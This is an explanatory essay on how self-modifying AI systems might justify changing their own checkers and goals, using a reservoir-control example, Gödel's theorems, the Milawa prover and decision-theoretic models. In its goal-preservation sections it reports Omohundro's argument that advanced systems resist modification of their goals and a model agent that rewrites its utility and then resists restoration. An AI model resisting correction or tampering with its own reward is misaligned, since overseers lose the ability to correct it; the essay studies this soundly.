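# Can self-modifying AI systems justify rewriting their own decision procedures?

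## What it means for an AI to justify a change in how it decides

A self-modifying AI system is one that can change the program it uses to decide what to do. The change can be small, such as a coding assistant adding a line to its standing instructions, or it can alter the component that approves changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems built around large language models that already make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories, tools and training, and in some cases to the procedure that produces the changes. Unless someone else judges the changes, such a system has to assess each one with its current reasoning, which may be what the change would replace. Logicians met a version of this problem in the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel showed what a mathematical theory can and cannot prove about itself. Researchers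 in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised goal-directed systems, took it up for AI in the 2010s.

A system's decision procedure is the rules or computations that turn its observations into actions. Self-modification is any action by a system that changes its own later decision procedure or builds another system to act in its place. The successor is the system that exists afterwards, whether or not it keeps the old name. A standard is whatever the system uses to judge a proposed change, such as a proof system, a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), a probability distribution, or a test. The acceptance rule is the part of the system that applies the standard and accepts or rejects the change.

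Suppose a program controls the outlet valve of a reservoir. It reads the water level, the inflow and the weather forecast, and sets the valve so that the dam does not overflow and the river below neither floods nor runs dry. Engineers and a search routine inside the program both propose new versions of it. A component called the checker examines every proposal, and the program installs only what the checker accepts. One proposal is to replace the checker itself. The new checker is faster, so it can accept good proposals that the old one rejects because it doesn't have time to analyse them. Should the program install it?

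### What a system might rewrite

Suppose first that the proposal had been more modest and only introduced a new skill, a formula for opening the valve when inflow is heavy. The checker can test the formula against decades of flood records. Mistakes are possible, but the test is not circular, because neither the records nor the checker depends on the formula.

A change to how the program forms beliefs is harder to judge. Suppose the proposed change is a new way to estimate inflow from rainfall. If the checker uses the old estimates to predict how the new method will perform, it will count the new method as wrong wherever the two disagree. Comparing both methods with measured inflows avoids this problem, because the measurements come from a gauge and don't depend on either method. But some belief-forming methods determine how much weight to give the gauge readings, and the readings are a much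 weaker test of those methods.

The problem is most serious with the new checker, because the old checker has to approve its own replacement. Errors in a checker are also harder to correct than errors in a valve formula, since the checker can catch a bad formula at the next review, while a bad checker keeps letting bad formulas through and may reject its own repair.

Finally, a system might rewrite its goals. A proposal might have the program maximise revenue from hydroelectric power and treat flooding as a cost like any other. No flood record can show that this is an improvement, because scoring the record requires a goal, and people disagree about whether to use the present goal or the future one.

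Pu and colleagues make similar distinctions among learned systems, using three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. One variant adds an instruction to run tests before submitting, which changes how it does its tasks but not how it learns. Another revises the prompt that selects its training examples to include more corrected cases of missed tests, which changes how later versions of the agent learn. The recursive variant revises the procedure that changes those selection rules. It replaces a procedure that proposed a single rule based on failure counts with one that searches over several candidate rules, and it tests the new procedure over whole cycles of improvement before keeping it.

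In all three variants, the acceptance criteria come from outside and stay fixed. Even the recursive agent changes only how proposals arise, not what counts as passing. The reservoir program is in a worse position because it is offered a new checker. Pu and colleagues warn elsewhere in their survey that once a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in what the score measures. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) take a formal approach to the hard case, describing tools for verifying a system that can replace itself, including its replacement mechanism, while always keeping some safety property.

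### Good, approved, and fit to rely on

The question "Is the new checker justified?" combines three separate questions: whether the change is in fact good, whether it meets the old standard, and whether anyone is entitled to rely on that result.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give notation that keeps goodness and approval apart. Let p be the current program and q the proposed one. J assigns each program its true score, so that q is an improvement when J(q) > J(p). V is the acceptance rule, and V(p,q) = 1 means that the rule approves replacing p by q. The two are different sorts of object. J may depend on everything a program would ever do, and there may be no way to compute it; for the reservoir it depends on floods that have not happened yet. V has to stop and return an answer. Two properties then connect them:

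- V is sound if it approves only improvements: whenever V(p,q) = 1, J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if it approves every improvement: whenever J(q) > J(p), V(p,q) = 1.

It is easy to make a checker sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. A checker that rejects every change is sound, though the reservoir program then never improves, and one that accepts every change is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that, for programs in general, no rule that always halts can have both properties, so a designer has to decide which errors to tolerate.

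Whether someone is justified in relying on a checker is a separate question from whether the checker is sound. If the reservoir's checker contains two programming errors that happen to cancel, so that it approves only good changes, it is sound. But an operator who has never examined it and has no record of its past verdicts still has no reason to trust it. Conversely, engineers may have carefully tested a checker for years before it approves a change that turns out badly. They were unlucky, but their reliance on it was reasonable. Pu and colleagues, following the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among others, define trustworthiness by whether reliance on a system is justified for its intended use. That depends on the evidence someone has about the link between V and J.

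Approval is the only one of the three that the program can observe directly. This is probably why people move from "the checker accepted it" to "it is better" and then to "we may depend on it", though each step needs its own argument.

### Approval from the old standard, the new one, or outside

It also matters who or what approves the new checker. It could be the old checker, the new checker itself, or a third party, such as a team of engineers or a separate verification tool.

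Self-approval by the new checker is very weak evidence, since a checker that accepts everything accepts itself. Self-rejection would be informative, because a new checker that rejects itself has a fault somewhere. Approval by the old checker is only as reliable as the old checker. Philosophers have long asked whether such support is viciously circular, and the problem is familiar in practice to people who write theorem provers, programs that construct or check mathematical proofs. In his thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, Jared Davis asks, "who verifies the verifier?"

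His answer was a prover named Milawa, which closely resembles the reservoir case. According to the project's web page, Kookamara's *Milawa*, the system begins with a proof checker, A, that is short enough for mathematicians to examine by hand. A verifies a more powerful checker, B, which verifies C, and so on. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how the running program replaces its own checker in this way until it reaches level 11. At each step, the current checker must prove that the new one is sound before the program admits it.

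The chain works because the later checkers accept only formulas that A would accept, and because trust in A comes from elsewhere. The later checkers can take a long stretch of reasoning in one step, but they prove no additional theorems, so the old checker only has to establish that the new one accepts nothing extra. To justify trust in A, Davis and Myreen used a different prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of its kernel carry out that logic faithfully, and that the software running the kernel, which includes 8,200 lines of machine code, executes it correctly. The proof did not cover a 200-line start-up program or the physical processor, and anyone who relies on the result also relies on HOL4. An old standard can therefore justify its replacement rigorously, but only given some separate reason to trust the old standard, which for Milawa came from people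 and from another program.

### What a formal theory can prove about itself

Much of the research on self-modifying agents assumes a checker that acts only on proofs. Following this research requires some knowledge of logic, but not much.

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference for deriving further statements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, there must be a mechanical method for deciding whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements that a machine can verify line by line, and a statement is provable if it is the last line of some proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. "Sound" is used for both theories and acceptance rules, and in both cases it means that nothing bad is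 accepted.

Consistency matters because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. Suppose the reservoir's checker accepts a new version only with a proof, in some theory T, that it will do at least as well as the current one. If T is inconsistent, such a proof exists for every proposal, including one that holds the valve shut through a flood. Soundness is a stronger requirement, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements, and a single false theorem about the valve could lead the checker to accept a version that floods the valley. The proof also applies only to the reservoir as T describes it. If that description omits a spillway that clogs with ice, even a correct proof doesn't show that the new version can handle the ice.

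*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes an agent with a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least that of the default. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the agent does no worse than its default as long as the theorems of T are true. People can accept this condition while reasoning outside T, but the question is whether the agent can accept it while reasoning within T.

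Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle here, because a consistent theory F that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel had already constructed a sentence G that F cannot prove if F is consistent. The argument for that result can be carried out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

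F cannot prove its own soundness either, because doing so would also prove its consistency. To prove its soundness, F would have to prove, for each statement A, that if A is provable in F then A is true. When A is "0 = 1", this amounts to saying that F proves no contradiction. Löb's theorem, a later refinement, shows that F can prove this conditional only for statements A that it already proves.

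The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the theorem concerns only derivability within F. Mathematicians may still have conclusive grounds for believing that F is consistent, and a different theory may prove it. The theorem also gives no reason to doubt F, because a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

For the reservoir, the difficulty appears when the old and new checkers both rely on T. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) spell out the inference we would like the program to make: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, and therefore the successor's is too. T cannot prove the middle step. Milawa avoids the problem because its old checker shows only the weaker claim that the new one accepts nothing the old one would reject. The full inference requires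 self-trust, which means that a system accepts in advance that the conclusions it would reach by its own methods are correct.

### The agent as part of its environment

Researchers in agent foundations reject the idea that a program can avoid the problem by keeping its old checker when it cannot justify a new one. Their objection comes from how they picture an agent.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. Since he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, so other things can alter her and she can alter herself. Standard theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model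 of an ideal learner, which assumes that its future versions will go on maximising expected utility. Any real program resembles Emmy. The reservoir's checker, for example, is a file on a disk that is as much a part of the world as the valve.

On this view, the program's future self is another part of the environment that its actions influence. Fallenstein and Soares build this into their model by defining an action as both what the agent does outwardly, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state it will be in afterwards. Leaving the code unchanged is then one possible choice of internal state, so they describe choosing not to self-modify as conceptually no different from choosing to self-modify. Demski and Garrabrant likewise see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and making sure that one's own goals stay the same.

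On the embedded view, staying the same also needs some justification. When the reservoir program rejects the new checker, it chooses as its successor a version that will use the old checker for another flood season. That may well be the right choice, since the old checker has a track record and changing nothing is seldom the most dangerous option. But the program or its engineers still have to weigh these reasons, which weaken if the old checker turns out to have a flaw.

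Checking a successor is harder than checking a valve formula. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent cannot work out in advance what a more intelligent successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. The agent has to argue from general features of how the successor chooses. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

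### Formal agents and learned systems

These arguments concern formal agents, whose axioms, rules of inference and goals are explicit, so one can prove theorems about them. Most systems that people build and run, such as large language models with the software around them, are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes mainly from training on data. A learned system usually accepts a change because the change scores well on a test. Moser and colleagues list the typical checks: a reward model (a network trained to score outputs), a suite of regression tests, and an automated reviewer.

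Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent reasoning about the world by formal logic is unrealistic. They defend the model by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, which is what a successor consists of, and that many of the difficulties probably have counterparts in systems without proofs. This defence is strongest when one can work out a successor's behaviour by analysing its source code. With a trained network, the code is a short program for multiplying large tables of numbers, and almost everything of interest is in the numbers. If the reservoir's new checker were such a network, there would be no theory T whose soundness the engineers could assess. They would have its verdicts on past proposals and some knowledge of how those proposals turned out, and they would have to decide how far they could rely on that record when judging new proposals.

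## Whether a standard of reasoning can vouch for itself

Engineers who rely on a checker's record assume that it will also do well on the next proposal. They might defend this assumption by saying that track records have been a good guide with other software, but that is another argument from a track record. If they cite a theorem of statistics instead, they have to justify the theorem's assumptions and the logic of its proof. Justifying a change requires a standard, and whatever justifies that standard needs a justification too.

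Sceptics in ancient Greece already used this regress. A chain of reasons can go on without end, return to an earlier claim, or stop at a claim with no reason behind it. An endless chain doesn't help a program that has to set a valve tonight. Stopping is practical, but if one unsupported claim is acceptable, it is hard to say why a worse one isn't. The remaining option is circular reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes William Alston's argument that people have no other way to show that perception, memory or reasoning is reliable. To check a memory, for example, they have to rely on memory at some point. Rejecting all circular arguments would therefore leave every basic source of belief without support, so philosophers have looked for differences among them.

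### Arguments that use the rule they defend

Modus ponens is the rule that leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Nearly every proof checker applies it or something equivalent. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, asks how anyone could be justified in believing that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. The obvious argument, which relies on the truth table for "if", itself uses modus ponens. It assumes that "p" and "if p, then q" are true, reads from the table that if both are true, then "q" is true, and concludes by modus ponens that "q" is true.

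A premise-circular argument, which Boghossian calls grossly circular, includes its conclusion among its premises. The argument for modus ponens is rule-circular, meaning that it uses the rule it defends in one of its steps, but none of its premises states that modus ponens is valid. A premise-circular argument can reach any conclusion, but a rule-circular argument can fail, because it needs suitable further premises, such as the truth table, and many rules can't be used to support themselves.

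Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows why adding the rule as a premise still leaves a rule unstated. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants it and still doesn't draw the conclusion. He now has three premises and wants a fourth that connects them to the conclusion, and the same thing happens with every premise Achilles adds.

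Drawing a conclusion is an act, and accepting more statements cannot replace it. Boghossian takes from Carroll the point that being disposed to reason by modus ponens is a different kind of state from believing that modus ponens is valid. The same distinction applies to software. If the reservoir's engineers add the sentence "install every version that has a valid proof" to the checker's database, nothing happens until some code reads and acts on it. A system can examine descriptions of all its rules, but it has to run some of those rules while it does so.

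Michael Dummett thinks the value of a rule-circular argument depends on its purpose. In "The Justification of Deduction" (1973), he separates arguments meant to persuade someone of a conclusion from arguments meant to explain why an accepted conclusion is true. Someone who doubts modus ponens will reject the truth-table argument for it, because the last step uses the rule, but the argument may still teach people who already reason by modus ponens why it works. Boghossian is unsure what explaining a law of logic would amount to, but he thinks the argument can justify belief in modus ponens even though it cannot persuade someone who doubts the rule, which is a stronger claim than Dummett's.

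His difficulty is that absurd rules can support themselves too. One such rule is "from any statement, infer that all snow is white". Its defender can assume an arbitrary statement P and use the rule to infer that all snow is white. It follows that if P, then all snow is white. Since P could be any statement, the rule seems never to lead from truth to falsehood.

Boghossian responds by accepting rule-circular arguments only for rules that give logical words their meaning. Someone who would never infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q" does not mean by "if" what other people mean by it. People who use "if" with its usual meaning are therefore entitled to the inference before they have defended it. The snow rule isn't part of what "all" means, so he would not accept a rule-circular argument for it.

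Boghossian admits that nobody has settled which rules determine what words mean. The remedy might cover a checker's logic, but it offers little support for the checker's rules about evidence, because someone can understand the word "flood" and still expect next year's floods to be unlike last year's. Even where the remedy works, it justifies a rule only for a reasoner who already uses it. Engineers who doubt one of the program's rules, like the sceptic, get no new reason to trust it from an argument that relies on it.

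### The reasoner who expects the opposite

The usual test case for rules about evidence is the counter-inductivist, who thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, a 2008 essay by the early AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes such minds. Asked why they keep a method that never works, they answer that it has never worked before. By their own rule this is an excellent reason, since a long run of failures is a sign of coming success.

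Suppose the reservoir has a checker of this kind. It has approved ten versions, and all ten caused floods. Because of those failures, it predicts that the eleventh will be fine, and it approves its own method. An ordinary inductive checker that has approved ten good versions also approves its own method. An operator who learns only that her checker approves its own method cannot tell which of the two she has. That approval would be evidence that the checker is good only if a bad checker were less likely to give it.

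Inductivists and counter-inductivists do respond differently to failure. If induction began to fail regularly, an inductivist would count the failures against it, whereas a counter-inductivist counts his own method's failures in its favour. This difference favours induction to anyone who already thinks that a method's failures count against it, but the counter-inductivist denies that they do.

Less perverse reasoners can also disagree about what a record shows. In an example from Yudkowsky, someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. A reasoner who assumes the urn's maker picked the chance of red at random, with every value equally likely, gives a probability of 4/11 that the next ball is red. One who assumes the urn began with ten balls of each colour gives 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red. Both follow the rules of probability, and their answers differ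 because they made different assumptions about the urn before the first draw.

Engineers face the same choice when a checker has made several mistakes. Each mistake is a reason to expect more if the cause is a constant tendency to err, but leaves fewer to come if the cause is a small number of programming errors that the engineers fix as they find them. To decide which explanation is right, the engineers need to know something about how the checker works, which they can't learn from its assessment of its own reliability.

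Testing whether a standard approves itself is still somewhat useful, because a standard can fail the test. Failure may reveal a conflict between the standard's verdicts and its own reliability. Passing shows only that this particular conflict is absent, and the counter-inductivist's standard also passes.

### Why a coherent method ranks itself first

Passing its own test is even weaker evidence for a method if the method could not have failed. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) imagines that the magazine Consumer Reports tells readers to buy only toaster X, but also that Consumer Reports is worthless and they should follow Smart Shopper, which recommends only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all this advice. Elga infers that no method of forming beliefs from evidence can coherently recommend a competing method over itself. A magazine that publishes ratings presents them as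 good, so it can't consistently add that contrary ratings are better. It therefore makes no special exception for itself when it ranks itself first every year.

David Lewis examined a related property in "Immodest Inductive Methods" (1971). An inductive method, in his sense, is a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly one believes things. Lewis calls a method immodest if it gives itself the highest estimated accuracy among the methods under consideration (Littlejohn 2019, *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*).

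A weather forecast shows how this happens. A forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7, which is her credence, or degree of belief. Her employer scores each report by squared error: the penalty is the square of the distance between the number she reports and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. If she reports r, the penalty she expects is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)².

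She expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.25 from reporting 0.9, and she expects a higher penalty from any number other than her own. She may still be wrong. If it rains on nine out of ten days like this one, the average penalty is 0.13 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.09 for reporting 0.9. She cannot see this because she calculates the averages with her own 0.7. A colleague with a credence of 0.9 would rank his own forecast first by the same formula, so neither self-assessment helps an employer decide whom to believe.

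The forecaster can still expect to gain from more evidence. Suppose she has not yet looked at the radar and thinks it equally likely to move her credence to 0.9 or to 0.5. She would expect a penalty of 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5, for an average of 0.17, which is better than the 0.21 she expects if she doesn't look. She therefore has a reason to check the radar, but not yet to change her forecast. She may end up reporting 0.9, which looks worse to her now than her current forecast, but she will do so only if the radar picture supports it. A longer run of her weather model could help in the same way. The calculation assumes that she will interpret the new information well. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle makes this kind of trust in one's later opinions precise.

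Immodesty stops a method from exchanging its verdicts for contrary ones on the same information, but it doesn't stop the method from improving how it reaches verdicts. The reservoir's old checker can approve a faster one because the faster one will finish analyses that the old one has to abandon. It cannot coherently approve a new checker on the grounds that it would accept a proposal the old one has fully analysed and judged dangerous. If the engineers show the old checker records in which such judgements usually turned out wrong, it has new evidence and should change its own verdict before it approves any replacement. This works only if the old checker can learn from the records. A counter-inductive checker would take its past errors as evidence that its next judgement will be right, so someone else would have to replace it.

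### Standards that undermine themselves or are silent

Elga directs his argument at the equal weight view, which holds that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield 2010) defines peers as people with the same evidence and equal ability to interpret it. The equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, as Brian Weatherson points out, and some of his equally talented and informed friends reject it. Anyone who follows the view and meets such peers has to become less confident in it.

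A standard of this kind is self-undermining because it sometimes counts against its own use. Critics make a similar objection to causal decision theory, which rates actions by their expected effects. Elga concludes that people should move toward their peers' views on many subjects, but not on disagreement itself. He defends this seemingly arbitrary exception the same way he defends the magazine that ranks itself first.

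Littlejohn replies that a person can suspend judgement about a rule and still follow it, so people can be required to be conciliatory, and sometimes to doubt that they should be, without being required to act in incompatible ways. Elga had anticipated this reply. He argues that as someone's confidence moves from one rule to another, she should also change the rule she follows, and then the incompatible demands return. This last step needs a further principle linking what people believe about rules to what they do, and Littlejohn questions whether any version of that principle can support the argument.

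In practice, a program can store a low estimate of its checker's reliability in one file while the checker keeps running from another. The designers decide whether the estimate affects the checker. If the estimate has a strong effect, the program can drop a bad checker sooner, but misleading evidence can also lead it to drop a good one.

Other standards yield no verdict on themselves, like the consistent theories in Gödel's and Löb's theorems, which cannot prove their own soundness. Unlike self-undermining, the lack of a verdict does not count against a standard. A checker that outputs only yes or no gives the same "no" whether it finds a fault in itself or merely fails to find a proof. Engineers can learn from a self-rejection only if the checker also reports which of these happened.

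### Working from inside

Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while they stand on others. On this view, a change is justified when the beliefs and methods that stay in place support it, so nobody needs a standard free of all assumptions. The reservoir program would revise its valve formula in roughly this way.

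But beliefs can support one another very well and still be unreliable, as the counter-inductivist's are. Neurath's picture also allows many small revisions, each supported by the beliefs held at the time, to add up to a standard that the original reasoner would have rejected. Milawa's designer guarded against this by requiring that later checkers accept only what the first one would accept.

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach argued that induction is the best bet available, without trying to show that it will succeed. Philosophers call this kind of argument a pragmatic vindication. Suppose we want to know how often, in the long run, storms of a certain kind overfill the reservoir. The inductive rule is to assume that the frequency observed so far will continue. If there is a stable long-run frequency, the estimates will eventually come as close to it as anyone likes and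 stay that close, and if there isn't one, no method can find it.

Requiring eventual success separates induction from counter-induction, which self-approval could not do. A counter-inductivist who always predicts one minus the observed frequency will settle near 0.7 when the true figure is 0.3. But the requirement is weak. A rule that ignores the data for the first million storms and copies the observed frequency afterwards also meets it. Infinitely many such rules qualify, and together they permit any forecast for the next storm. A guarantee about the long run also does not protect a dam that might fail this winter.

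Yudkowsky accepts that justification is circular but says this shouldn't stop anyone from examining it. He uses his brain to judge how well his brain works and how well Occam's razor (the preference for simpler theories) has worked, because he has nothing else to use. He contrasts this with exempting some assumption from examination. If one of his principles does badly by his own best assessment, he changes it and then re-examines everything with the improved principles.

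He does not accept every circular justification. In one example, a sheet of paper carries two claims. One says that everything on the sheet is true, and the other says that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The claims support each other, but nothing in the paper's history would have made them match the facts about helium. He argues that brains do have such a history, because natural selection would have quickly eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before.

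The argument about natural selection is a product of inductive science, so it cannot persuade a counter-inductivist. Yudkowsky concedes this and says he isn't trying to win arguments against someone who starts with no assumptions. A more damaging objection is that he offers no test for telling good loops from bad ones. He leaves this to common sense and admits that people with a bad loop will call it good. This is a problem for anyone writing an acceptance rule, because the rule must also assess any common sense the program has.

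His question about history is more useful to an engineer, who can ask what process produced a checker and whether that process would have eliminated a bad one. People read Milawa's first checker, and another prover verified it. A trained checker was kept because it passed certain tests, and that process eliminates only the bad checkers that those tests can expose.

### When examination costs time

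Advice to keep examining one's principles is hard to follow when each examination takes time. The reservoir program might stop its usual calculations to look for a faster algorithm, and find one that soon saves more time than the search took. It could then add a procedure for deciding how long such searches should last, and another for improving that procedure. Each layer may be worth adding at the time, but all of them take time away from controlling the valve, and a flood may arrive while the program is still working on them. The program has to stop adding layers somewhere, and the last layer, which governs all the others, will have had the least testing.

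Some readers of Demski and Garrabrant see this as a challenge to the study of agents that are part of their environment. Such an agent would need a theory of how to spend its effort that is accurate enough to justify what it does and small enough for it to use. These readers doubt that such a theory exists beyond toy problems. The same doubt applies to outside reviewers, who are also limited and must stop checking at some point.

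One answer is that a single decision procedure can apply to itself, so a hierarchy of separate procedures is unnecessary. Whatever the procedure learns about making decisions also helps it decide how to improve. But a procedure general enough to handle both floods and algorithms has many smaller parts. Each part runs without invoking the whole procedure, and those small steps still need some justification.

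Another answer is to distinguish a system's foundations, such as its axioms, from its rules of thumb, such as a rule for choosing which proposals to analyse first. The program can easily correct a rule of thumb by comparing its choices with the results of full analysis, whereas a change to the axioms can affect everything built on them. This is a good reason to be more careful with the axioms, but the program is still short of time. It may use a rule of thumb thousands of times for every full analysis, so it never checks most of those uses.

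Designers can also keep a small core of the program fixed and prove a bound on its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best strategy in some class. The program then doesn't have to review its core while it runs, because the designers have already done so. The proof is of little use, though, if no strategy in the class is good enough for the real reservoir. Such proofs also usually assume that the program can recover from its early mistakes, which may not be possible if it has to overfill a dam to learn the dam's limits.

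## Whether present or future goals judge the change

The program's goal determines which strategy counts as best in a regret bound. Decision theory usually represents the goal by a single utility function. The program rates an action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. But if an action would install a different utility function, either the old function or the new one could be used to score what happens afterwards, and the instruction to maximise expected utility does not specify which.

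The proposal to make the reservoir program maximise hydroelectric revenue is an example of this problem. The change is excellent by the new goal but bad by the present one, because a successor that pursues revenue will keep the water dangerously high.

### Omohundro's case for goal preservation

The best-known argument for using the present goal comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His reasoning, which Omohundro (2009) also sets out in *AGI-08 Talk*, comes down to four premises:

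1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to do best by its goal.
2. It can change its goal, and it foresees that a later version will act on whatever goal it then has.
3. A future in which the later version pursues the present goal does better by that goal than a future in which it pursues another.
4. The system compares these futures by its present goal.

If all four hold, the system will not change its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that someone tries to make value checkers as well. The robot resists because it would then play less chess.

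Few programs contain an explicit utility function, so Omohundro has a separate argument for premise 1. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up time and fuel without being any better off by their own preferences. A system that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove such faults, and a system with none of them behaves as if it maximised some utility function. This supports premise 1 only in part, because a system with circular preferences has no settled goal to protect until it gives up at least one of them, and the preferences themselves don't determine which.

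Premise 4 describes one way of building an agent, and a programmer can easily build one that works differently. The premise therefore needs stating, even though the system has only its present goal when it chooses.

### Three ways to score the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turn Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model and look for cases where it fails. At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation. As Fallenstein and Soares also assume, an action determines what the agent will be afterwards. In this model, the action does so by choosing the policy that will select the agent's next action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and observations. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead,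 then follows the best policy for that function.

An agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. Utility n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is also between 0 and 1, so later steps count less. The total discounted utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ).

Let h be the history so far and h′ the history after the next action and observation. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the ones it will have after the action. V(h′, π) is the value of everything after h′ if π chooses the actions, and E is the average over the observations the agent expects. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the value Q of an action:

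- Hedonistic: Q = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

V repeats the same calculation at every later step. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function installed at that step, while the other two agents score every later step with their present utility function, u.

The ignorant agent violates Omohundro's second premise. It assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even if it installs a different one. An agent might work this way if its designers never considered that it could alter itself. The hedonistic agent violates the fourth premise, because it aims only for its later versions to give high scores by their own standards. Its formula also ignores the new policy, but Everitt and colleagues note that the agent would still have an incentive to change its goal if π were replaced with π′.

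"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic agent types the command at once because doing so gives it the highest possible total utility, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. All chess moves are then equally good to it, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving and preventing anyone from restoring the old function. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it expects to play the same chess either way. A realistic agent doesn't type the command because it foresees that its modified self would have no reason to win.

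### A worked example

Suppose the reservoir program receives the same offer. By its present goal, competent control of the valve earns 0.8 per season. A successor with the new goal has no reason to prefer any valve setting, so assume it leaves the valve where it is, which earns 0.2 per season by the present goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a constant 0.8 per season is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 in total. The program controls the valve competently this season whatever it decides, and any successor takes over next season.

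| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the new goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | New goal |
| Ignorant | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 | Present goal |

The ignorant program's tie is dangerous because a small side benefit could break it. Everitt and colleagues assume that a modification has no side effects, but if the new goal freed a little useful memory, the program would install it, losing 5.4 points by its present goal while expecting to lose nothing.

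Another problem with the hedonistic program is that its decision depends on the arbitrary scale of the new utility function. Suppose that running the dam for revenue earns 0.95 per season on the revenue scale. The program compares this with 0.8 on its present scale and accepts the change. If the engineers halve every score on the revenue scale, the successor behaves exactly as before, because the scores keep their order and relative sizes. But the program now compares 0.475 with 0.8 and rejects the change. Scoring both futures with one function avoids this problem. That function could be the present one or one that represents the engineers' own goal.

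### Why the realistic agent loses nothing

Everitt and colleagues prove that the ability to rewrite itself does not harm a realistic agent, as judged by its original goal. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, taking the effects of self-modification into account, then every policy it later installs also chooses optimal actions by that first function, whatever it observes.

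The proof begins by showing that self-modification can't raise the best attainable score. Any series of policies an agent installs produces some pattern of actions in the world in response to observations, and a single unchanging policy could produce the same pattern. The model assumes that utilities and observations depend only on the agent's actions in the world, not on its modifications, so the unchanging policy scores just as high. At least one optimal policy therefore never modifies itself.

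Next, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far but now installs a successor that would act badly after some observation. It could have installed its original policy instead, which would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. Because the agent gives every observation some positive probability, the successor has a strictly lower expected value, so installing it was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The successor must therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it installs.

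The theorem allows harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. This guarantee is weak because it also holds for ignorant agents, whose other optimal policies may do damage.

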